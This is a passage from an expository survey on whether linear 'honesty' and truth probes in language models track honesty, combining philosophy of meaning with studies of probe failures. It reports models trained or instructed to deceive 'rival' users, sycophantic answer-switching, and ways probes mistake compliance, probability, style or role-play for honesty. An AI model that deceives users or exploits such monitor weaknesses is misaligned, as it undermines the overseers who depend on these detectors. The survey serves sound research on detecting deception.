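Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbots share our meanings, because they think a speaker's words need intentions behind them. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant. More generally, any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and speakers' attitudes have to connect it to one of them.

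They argue that language models lack such attitudes. Tokens often aren't words, models learn only to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, with nothing in its numbers to show which. The output seems meaningful because readers interpret it, as they might interpret a sentence that Putnam's ant happened to trace. If this is right, a model that outputs "The Moon landing was staged" asserts nothing, so it is neither lying nor being honest.

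Their claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant is a weak reason, because it is true only of the first vector, as the example of "bank" showed. Their own account of intentions also doesn't rule out a model having the relevant intention. A speaker has it if an internal state with the right content explains what she says, even if she doesn't think about conventions. So whether a model can have the intention depends on whether its internal states have content, which the other theories are meant to settle.

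Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a model's training text comes with a history of use. If Lucy reads on a bad website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen expect any intention required to be very slight, and see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

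Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If English\* text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would learn exactly the same weights. They infer that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. An externalist can accept the thought experiment but resist the conclusion, because Burge's two patients are also the same inside and yet mean different things by "arthritis".

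Even if they are right about the output, the model's activations may still represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to a person who has beliefs and desires but can't speak French.

### Contents with no English name

The choice so far has been between honesty and some other familiar thing. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that it might be neither.

Cappelen and Dever's earlier work, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), is closer to the causal theories. In their example, a bank's AI system gives a customer named Lucie a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The system learned from millions of past cases scored by human assessors. With different training data, the same program might have come to evaluate people's politics. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history, adapting theories of human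 reference by removing details that apply only to humans. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. For "honest", that source isn't obvious, because a lot of text uses the word in phrases like "to be honest, I prefer tea".

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine feeding an AI system hospital records, weather data and traffic logs to learn why lifespans in a community are falling. The system picks out a factor shared by some patients, a flock of birds and a weather system, for which no human language has a word. Even a chatbot that writes in English might use our words to express contents of its own.

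An honesty direction could stand for a category that includes honest testimony, careful lab reports and well-commented computer code, but excludes some honest jokes. Neither "honest" nor "confident" would then describe it exactly, just as neither "cosy" nor "friendly" may capture a foreign word with no English equivalent. Cappelen and Dever suggest ways to communicate across such a gap, such as finding a similar or overlapping human concept. "Honest" might be the best available translation and still be wrong in some cases. This is only a possibility, but Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features that models learn won't match any human concept.

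Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding rather than giving a single verdict on whether a model understands something. At the first, a model has one internal state that connects many appearances of a thing. At the second, it connects such states into facts and keeps track of changes. At the third, it replaces memorised facts with a principle that explains them. A model could have a state that responds to many kinds of lie, but lose track of which witness lied about what. It could also respond to the lies and keep track of who told them, but have no general rule for new cases. They stress that advanced mechanisms exist alongside crude shortcuts in the same model, so a model might use its best grasp of honesty for one question and the speaker's tone for the next.

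Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, adds that a system can have a state with the right content and use it well, yet still lack some related abilities. Suppose two systems have the same map of six places and answer every question about routes correctly. Each then receives a full report of the connections in a new area. One draws a new map, while the other can only use the old one. No question about the first map would have revealed this difference. Similarly, a model could apply the ordinary standard of honesty perfectly but be unable to learn from examples a stricter one, such as a lawyer's duty of candour to a court.

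### Inside the model or outside it?

Three hypothetical models have identical weights. Researchers trained the first on ordinary English, a random number generator produced the second, and the third learned from speakers of English\*, in which "honest" means "loyal".

If content depends only on conceptual role, the honesty direction has the same content in all three models, and someone could in principle work out that content from the weights alone. Informational theories and Fodor's theory also require facts about the model's surroundings, because they define content by what the direction responds to or would respond to. The model's past doesn't affect content on these theories, so the direction would have the same content in the accidental model as in the first one if both read the same texts.

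On a function-based theory, the accidental model's direction represents nothing at first. Researchers would need the first model's training data and a record of what earned reward to find out what its direction represents. On Cappelen and Dever's causal theory, what a direction represents also depends on history. On social externalism, the first and third models' directions represent different things because "honest" has a different meaning in each community. The accidental model would have to start talking with people before it could borrow a concept from them.

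## Do honesty probes track honesty or something that usually accompanies it?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke supposes that he has never added a number as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" Kripke has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's earlier sums all fit both rules, but if he meant quus, he should have answered 5 this time.

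The sceptic argues that nothing about Kripke's past or his inclinations could settle which rule he meant, because his inclinations include mistakes and don't cover numbers too long to take in. Philosophers still disagree about that argument. A probe raises an easier version of the puzzle. Researchers train it on a finite set of labelled answers, and honesty is only one of the rules that fit the labels. But they can test the probe on a case where two of those rules disagree, just as 68 + 57 separates addition from the sceptic's rival rule. The hard part is thinking of the rival rules, which researchers need before they can know which cases to try.

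### Truth or the prescribed answer?

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe's training examples fit two rules perfectly. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 1 or 0. The user then claims to be the model's ally or rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the letter that stands for each value varies between prompts, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to give.

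Each trial has a true value and a prescribed answer, and on ally trials these are the same. Training a probe on ally trials to detect the truth therefore uses the same labels as training it to detect the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials cannot show whether it detects the truth or the prescribed answer.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, which has an exact consequence for the AUROC. Let s(x) be the probe's score for a trial x. Pick a random rival trial x₁ where the flag is 1, and another, x₀, where it is 0. If the probe is supposed to detect the truth, x₁ is the positive example, so

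AUROC(truth) = P(s(x₁) > s(x₀)).

If it is supposed to detect the prescribed answer, x₀ is the positive example, because the model should tell a rival "1" when the flag is 0. So

AUROC(prescribed) = P(s(x₀) > s(x₁)).

Each pair counts toward one AUROC or the other, with ties split equally, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, suppose the probe scores two flag-1 trials at 0.3 and 1.2, and two flag-0 trials at 0.9 and 1.8. The flag-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

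Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. They therefore still contained information about the truth, although someone who had only the ally-trained probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it. The ally-trained probe detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. It could also have been detecting the answer the model was about to give, since for rivals this was always the prescribed one.

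The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, compared with 350 for the other probe, and some of them were labelled rival trials, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two rules. Jayabahu also didn't keep this probe's scores on held-out ally trials, which would have shown whether a single probe works for both kinds of user. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out or takes to be true.

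To test this, Jayabahu made some models infer the value, for instance by telling them how many items were in each of two queues and that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. In the original game, the probe could read the stated value by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in later layers wasn't just reading a copy. But three attempts to use rewards to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred value all failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 holds only for a value that the prompt states.

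Training on ally trials doesn't always produce a probe for the prescribed answer. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, and for these models the ally-trained probes had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. Incidental details can determine which rule a probe follows. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B with different wordings of the system prompt. Both probes were right on every held-out ally trial that used one of the wordings, but on rival trials with the same wording, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. In this respect they closely resemble plus and quus, which give the same answers in some cases and different answers in others.

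### Fifteen personas and three confounders

The results of honesty probes in ordinary conversation have more alternative explanations than this. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject the relevant facts. The personas include present-day people, such as a flat-earther, fictional characters, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter world, and historical figures, such as a medieval physician.

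Most of the earlier probes separated the assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But the true answers all came with one system prompt and the false ones with others, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second version with both the true and the false answers placed after the persona's prompt, as though the flat-earther had sometimes said that the Earth is round.

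They also wrote three tests in which a true answer lacks something that true answers usually have. In the likelihood test, the model plays a quiz that gives a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, it assigns a much higher probability to another wrong answer than to a right one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows it to answer 42. In the compliance test, the prompt requires a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong answer appears as "[11]".

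The table gives each probe's AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B. Eight of the probes come from earlier work. Von Klinski and colleagues adapted one of these to chats to make the probe in the second row, and they designed the probe in the last row.

| What the probe learned from | Personas, different prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
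| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
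| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" with yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" with yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Facts, with some instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

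The most striking results are in the compliance column. Truth and compliance are opposite labels in this test, as truth and the prescribed answer were for rivals, so a probe that scores 0.032 for truth scores 0.968 for compliance. The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" gives most results backwards, which makes it look like an exception. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.804 on the personas with different prompts and 0.044 in the compliance column, much like the others.

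The compliance test may not be about honesty, since the researchers supplied both answers and "[11]" looks more like an arithmetic mistake than a lie. In that case, neither answer is more honest than the other, so a probe that tracked only honesty should score about 0.5. Most of these probes score far below that.

The probe in the last row was trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The true answer in these examples disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely, so the probe can't learn to rely on compliance or likelihood. This makes its perfect scores on two of the confounder tests unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because its training data contained no personas. It did worst on fictional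 characters. On Llama, the British wizard had the lowest score, 0.892 with the same prompt.

These three confounders don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 on the personas with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of undiscovered confounders.

### Is a falsehood told in character a lie?

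Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also tested probes on role-play, but labelled it honest. They used two probes for Llama 3.3 70B that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained, one on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. They wrote prompts in which the model says something false or misleading without trying to fool anyone. In some it plays an actor rehearsing a student's invented excuse, or a 14th-century farmer who says that the human eye can see evil spirits. In others it is sarcastic or plays a game of "wrong answers only", and they labelled those answers honest too.

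Both probes wrongly flagged between 87% and 100% of answers as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, played the game or recited a line, but less than 36% when it only translated or rephrased someone else's lie. The probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the farmer's answers, while the one trained on instructions flagged 4%. These rates depend on where the researchers set the threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with AUROCs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intention to deceive, and may respond to role-play, falsehood or talk about deception.

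Gupta and colleagues label the farmer as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician as lying when he says that bleeding strengthens a patient with a fever. The two characters don't differ in any important way, but the studies use different concepts of honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues judge a statement by what the default assistant believes, while Gupta and colleagues look for an intention to mislead.

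| Answer | Contradicts the default assistant's belief? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| The physician's advice on bleeding | Yes | No |
| A sarcastic remark that nobody has heard of the Mona Lisa | Yes | No |
| A press statement that denies a known fault | Yes | Yes |
| A true answer that hides an affair, like Mary's | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of one concept would misclassify three of these four answers by the standard of the other. A probe that flags the farmer is therefore right if the goal is to catch falsehoods a user might believe, but wrong if the goal is to catch a model scheming. Both goals are reasonable, and the word "honesty" could refer to either.

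But probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fail whether they are meant to detect intentions or false answers. They flag sarcasm, and they scored 0.438 on the personas with the same prompt. Probes trained on role-play may detect false answers better, since they scored 0.819 on those personas. Gupta and colleagues' labels also share a weakness with Ren and colleagues' tests, because neither group checked for an intention in the model itself.

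### Does the direction follow what the model finds probable?

A model can express the same answer in many ways. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all continuations that give an answer its "answer basin", and their total probability its "mass". Suppose a user asks whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the model gives possible continuations these probabilities.

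| Continuation | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Yes | 0.35 |
| "No" | No | 0.25 |
| "No, they can't" | No | 0.20 |
| "It is far too narrow" | No | 0.15 |
| Anything else | Neither | 0.05 |

The most probable single continuation is "Yes", but the answer "no" has a total probability of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for "yes". Yu and colleagues also measure how concentrated the model's answers are by calculating the probability that two answers picked at random agree, which here is 0.60² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.485. It would be 1 if the model were certain.

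They hypothesize that these quantities explain directions that researchers have named after correctness, safety or lack of bias. Activations at the end of a question should lie further along one direction when the answers are more concentrated, and activations at the end of an answer should lie further along another when that answer has more mass. If so, a probe for correctness works only because the model usually gives correct answers more mass than wrong ones.

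To test this, Yu and colleagues trained probes to prefer correct answers to questions about science, social bias and safety. They used two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one group of probes on examples where the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, and a second group on examples where it gave the wrong answer more. The labels were correct in both sets. They compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. For all four models and all three kinds of question, the first group did better than the baseline on new questions, and the second group did worse.

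Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers to the same question, labeled by which answer had more mass. On new science questions, such a probe for the smaller Qwen model still scored the correct answer highest 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. It presumably succeeded because the model gives correct answers more mass.

Steering could also favor the wrong answer. For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, then added this vector on questions about bias and safety. The answer that started with more probability gained more, whether it was correct or wrong. For example, a push like this could turn a 60–40 split into 75–25, whichever answer had the 60. On questions that the model mostly gets right, this would look like steering towards the truth.

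This would be a problem for anyone who wants to detect truth, but it may matter less for honesty. In these experiments, nobody gives the model a reason to lie. If it assigns more probability to a wrong answer, it has probably made a mistake, like George, and by Ren and colleagues' definition it may well believe that answer. Training a probe on such examples teaches it to prefer answers the model rejects. So the directions may follow something close to the model's beliefs, which are what an honest speaker reports. But they may also follow what people often write, and the experiments don't distinguish the two.

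When something pushes a model to answer falsely, it can assign a high probability to an answer it doesn't believe. In von Klinski and colleagues' quiz, the false answer gets nearly all the probability. A probe that tracked probability would score near 0 there, but the probes trained on factual statements scored 0.982 and 1.000. Other probes fell to between 0.4 and 0.8. The hypothesis that probes track probability may therefore describe some probe directions well and others badly. Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences, where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones, also count against the hypothesis as an account of every truth probe.

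Yu and colleagues studied question answering, mostly with fixed lists of possible answers, because it is difficult to estimate the probability mass of every answer in free conversation. None of their tasks measured honesty directly, and none of the four models had been trained as an assistant. They found the steering reversal in one model, on two sets of questions.

### Style and varied training data

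A probe trained on plainly written answers may also fail when the model answers in a different style, such as pirate speech. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested this with eight styles, including Shakespearean, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Probes trained with honest and deceptive system prompts scored at least 0.993 on ordinary answers from four Gemma 3 models. Across the eight styles, their average score fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.485 for the one with 27 billion. The proposed explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites whatever cues the probe had learned.

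Varied training data helped a lot. When the training set included four of the styles, probes averaged 0.979 on the other four for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. But much of the larger model's recovery from 0.485 came from changing the layer the probe read. At the new layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921, and the varied data raised that to 0.983.

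It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In the original data, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers may not have been deceptive, because the model gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probes detected these about as well as actual false answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both, so they must have been responding to the instruction to deceive, or to some effect of it, rather than to the false answer. Such a probe could help find models operating under deceptive instructions, but it would be much less useful for deciding which of their statements to distrust.

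The study did rule out one rival explanation. Lying might make a model less certain of its next word, and a probe could then detect lying by measuring that uncertainty. But the correlation between the probes' scores and this uncertainty was never stronger than 0.454, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about the probability of whole answers, not of the next word.

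### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what its name suggests, which they call construct validity. An intelligence test that mostly measured vocabulary would have poor construct validity, even if it predicted school grades well. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applies the idea to probes and gives a short proof that even a perfect AUROC doesn't establish construct validity.

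A probe can separate honest answers from dishonest ones perfectly even if its score also depends on tone. Let T be 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one, and let N be 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a hesitant one. One probe computes T, and another computes T + 0.8N. The second gives honest answers 1.8 or 1.0 and dishonest ones 0.8 or 0, so every honest answer scores higher than every dishonest one, and both probes have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting a hesitant lie in a confident tone raises the second probe's score from 0 to 0.8, although the answer is no more honest.

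Klein's test is to make edits of this kind and divide the change in score by the average gap between the two classes, which gives 0.8 in the example. He tried it on probes for sentiment and occupation, not honesty, in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. For restaurant reviews, the probe's target was the reviewer's opinion of the service, and the edits changed only the opinion of the food. For short biographies, the target was whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse, and the edits changed only signs of gender such as pronouns and first names.

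The training data linked the target (service or occupation) to another feature (food or gender) in 90% of examples. Among Qwen probes with nearly the same AUROC, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap, and changing the gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42%. When Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms as a control, the scores typically moved by 1% to 6%. AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were most sensitive, and its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the data.

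A probe can pick up a link that exists only in its training data. In ordinary product reviews, customers refer to themselves about equally often whether or not they are pleased. But when Klein chose training examples in which negative opinions went with first-person writing, the probes became sensitive to first-person writing. When the training data had no such link, the systematic effect largely disappeared. Choosing the probe that did best on examples that didn't fit the link also helped. For the biographies, this lowered Qwen's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost no loss of AUROC.

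Honesty is harder to edit than sentiment because it isn't always visible in the words. George could say "The enemy has weapons of mass destruction" sincerely or as a lie, so an editor would have to change the story around him. In one version, George hasn't read a report that says there are no weapons, and in the other he has. His statement conflicts with the report in both versions, but he has reason to think it false only in the second. A probe for honesty should respond strongly to this change, and hardly at all when the editor makes George sound more confident or swaps a few neutral words.

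That experiment would test whether a model distinguishes honesty from error in a story. Testing a probe on the model's own honesty would require a setup like the one Ren and colleagues used, in which the model's belief is known and the model has a reason to contradict it.

### Designing a better test

To design a good test, researchers first have to decide whose belief counts and whether dishonesty requires an intention to mislead, since a sarcastic answer has no correct label until they do. They then have to list the features a probe might detect instead of honesty, such as truth, compliance, probability and a confident tone. If honesty and these four features can each be present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of answer. Some will be rare or hard to produce, and a test doesn't need all of them. But for each of the four features, both the test and the training data need answers that are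 honest without having the feature, or have it without being honest.

A test of a deception probe should include harmless falsehoods, such as jokes and recitations. Researchers should also check that a "deceptive" model is deceiving. Two of Jayabahu's models seemed to deceive rivals about half the time, but splitting the results by the flag's true value showed that they gave every rival the same answer, which was false whenever the flag had the other value.

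When researchers compare models or prompts, they should report scores from both one fixed probe and probes retrained for each condition. In Jayabahu's comparison of 14 system prompts for the same model, a single fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials. Retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own could look like evidence that some prompts scramble the representation of truth. Fixed probes can also mislead. Some trained on stated values fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, although retrained probes could still read it perfectly.

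The greatest practical difficulty is finding lies to train on. Researchers needed labelled examples of a model deceiving rivals to separate truth from the prescribed answer. If nobody has yet caught a model lying, its developers may have no such examples. They can instruct it to lie or write false answers for it, but a probe trained on these may learn to detect the instruction or the unfamiliar text instead of dishonesty.

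## Does the representation cover all the cases that the concept covers?

A juror who has only heard people lie about money can usually recognise a lie about a love affair. If she couldn't, we would suspect she had learned something narrower than the concept of a lie. Researchers test probes on new kinds of cases to check for the same problem. A probe that succeeds can't have learned a rule that holds only for the training material, though it may have learned some other rule that also covers the new cases.

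A probe that fails on a new kind of case may have missed a general representation that the model does have, so the failure is only limited evidence that the model lacks one. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on allies failed on rivals even though the activations still contained the truth.

### Negated sentences

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The networks worked on topics left out of their training, so they seemed to have found a general representation of truth. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then rebuilt the networks for another model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the networks did worse than chance. New networks that were also trained on negated statements about companies still did poorly on negated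 scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the networks had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not more widely.

That was probably right about the networks, but the models did contain a more general direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that truth shifts activations in two ways at once. They approximate the activation of a statement as

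a ≈ μ + τg + τpn

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g points from false to true in every case, while n points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

In a toy model, suppose μ is (0, 0), g is (1, 0) and n is (0, 2). If we train a probe by taking the difference of averages, using only affirmative statements gives a direction like (1, 2), while using both affirmative and negated statements gives one like (1, 0).

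| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly, even though a direction that works for both already existed.

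In Llama 3 8B, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on German sentences and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", though its training data included neither. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier based on the two directions using only simple facts, and it still detected lies that models told in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy.

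Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the two directions at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations, just as in the toy model. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about a third. The general direction dominated in the middle layers that followed, so Poulis and colleagues think the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing. The same training method can therefore produce a probe that fails at one layer and one that succeeds a few layers later, so a failure at a single layer is weak evidence about the model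 as a whole.

### Facts that a model has to work out

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions worked well for statements that only require a model to recall a fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and much less well for statements that also require it to count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities, where a model can compare two facts without really counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the first probe missed.

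Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked on other one-operation equations, and at layer 25 they even transferred to the city sentences with an average AUROC of 0.96. But they did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Probes trained on two-operation equations still scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

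These results may reflect what the models knew more than how they represent truth. A person can have the concept of truth without being able to tell at a glance whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 is true. The wrong equations in the study were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate wouldn't have helped much. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions, and they tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. If a model hasn't worked out an answer, there is nothing for a truth direction to encode, and a wrong guess needn't be dishonest.

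When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about a city, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for this result, because the model had stored the same facts in both cases. It may encode truth differently when evaluating a sentence than when only processing one. The question also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-operation equations did poorly on plain city sentences but had an AUROC of 0.96 when both kinds of statement came with such a question.

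### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2026, some studies had found truth directions that worked across many topics, and others had found directions that failed outside the material used to train them. Ying and colleagues argue that both findings can be right, because a model may have general and specific truth directions at once. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

The representation was tested on five kinds of truth: truth by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical truth, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical truth, where the model judges whether an action is wrong. The evaluation also included three existing tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as hiding insider trading, and two new kinds of lying.

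The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The second was what they call expectation-inverted lying. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expected falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the *true* statements as lies.

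Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance on the two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. Yet a probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. So general directions existed, but the earlier probes hadn't captured them. But because this probe's training data included every kind it was tested on, its success doesn't show that a probe trained on varied data would work on a new kind of lie.

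The labels for both kinds of lying are open to dispute. A student who defers to a physics professor may have sincerely changed her mind. Llama changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident, as would someone who weighs expert opinion sensibly. Few people would say that the pretend liar lies when it tells the truth. On that dataset, a perfect truth detector should get an AUROC of 0, and a detector of what the user expects should get 1. The direction that works everywhere can't be a pure truth direction, because it has to put true statements on the lying side whenever the prompt asks for falsehoods. It may be closer to representing whether an answer fits what the context calls for. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had already found that simple probes can predict the "True" or "False" that a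 model's instructions require, even when it is told to judge statements incorrectly.

### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Two probes can point in very different directions and still agree about nearly every answer. Suppose that in a test set the first number of an activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But the second number varies much less than the first, so it has little effect on how either probe ranks the answers.

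Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each direction by how much the test data varies along it. Their measure is

similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂) / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

where w₁ and w₂ are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data, a table of how its numbers vary separately and together. If the two numbers in the example vary independently, the similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%.

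The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on that kind of data is nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores follow it closely will also do well. This result is useful mainly as a warning about how to interpret earlier findings. Researchers had found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, and some had concluded that models have several separate notions of truth. But the space has 8,192 dimensions and the data varies appreciably along fewer than 100, so probes with nearly perpendicular directions may still give similar scores.

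Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change how similarly a model represents two kinds of truth. Before post-training, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth, excluding the ethical one, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. After post-training, the AUROC fell to 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than the models they come from. However, the evidence is a correlation in a few models, and in the Qwen models the shift in directions appeared only when the probes were more strongly regularised (penalised for large weights).

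### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations in stages.

1. They trained a probe on all the datasets together, which gave one general direction.
2. They subtracted from every activation its component along that direction. For example, the activation (2, 1) lies 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which lies 0 along it.
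3. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until they had five general directions, all perpendicular to one another.
4. They did the same for groups of related datasets, to remove directions that only some of them shared.
5. They trained probes on one dataset at a time, using whatever information was left.

The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

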